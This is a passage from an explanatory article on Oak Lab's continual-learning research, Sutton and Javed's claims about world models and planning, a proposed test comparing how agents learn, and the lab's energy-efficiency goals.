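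Nobody has shown that either change works in a large language model. Javed doubts that they can be added to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the start, so Oak Lab would train a new one from scratch. Sutton and Javed also say that current AI lacks agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it using abstractions they found themselves. Sutton first made the broader claim that no system learns a model and plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, a reinforcement learning system, is one, since it learned a model of each game and used it to plan. Javed's narrower claim about self-discovered abstractions is easier to defend.

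A fair test would give agents the same long job, such as months of work on one company's software. One agent would keep its weights frozen and take notes, another would receive periodic batch updates, and a third would update its weights after every task. Researchers would measure performance on new tasks, retention of old skills and total computation used. If the agent with notes kept improving as fast as the others, the case for changing weights during use would be weak. If it stopped improving while the third agent continued to improve, the result would support Sutton's position, which currently lacks such evidence.

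An early defeat for Oak Lab wouldn't settle the question, because Javed expects results to get worse before they get better. He says the company's most distant target, a trillion-weight model that keeps learning on 20 watts, is impossible with today's memory chips. Sutton estimates that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, or improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so the company would need to run such a model on 2,000 watts today to reach 20 watts in a decade. Sutton hopes to have the learning algorithm itself working within a couple of years.
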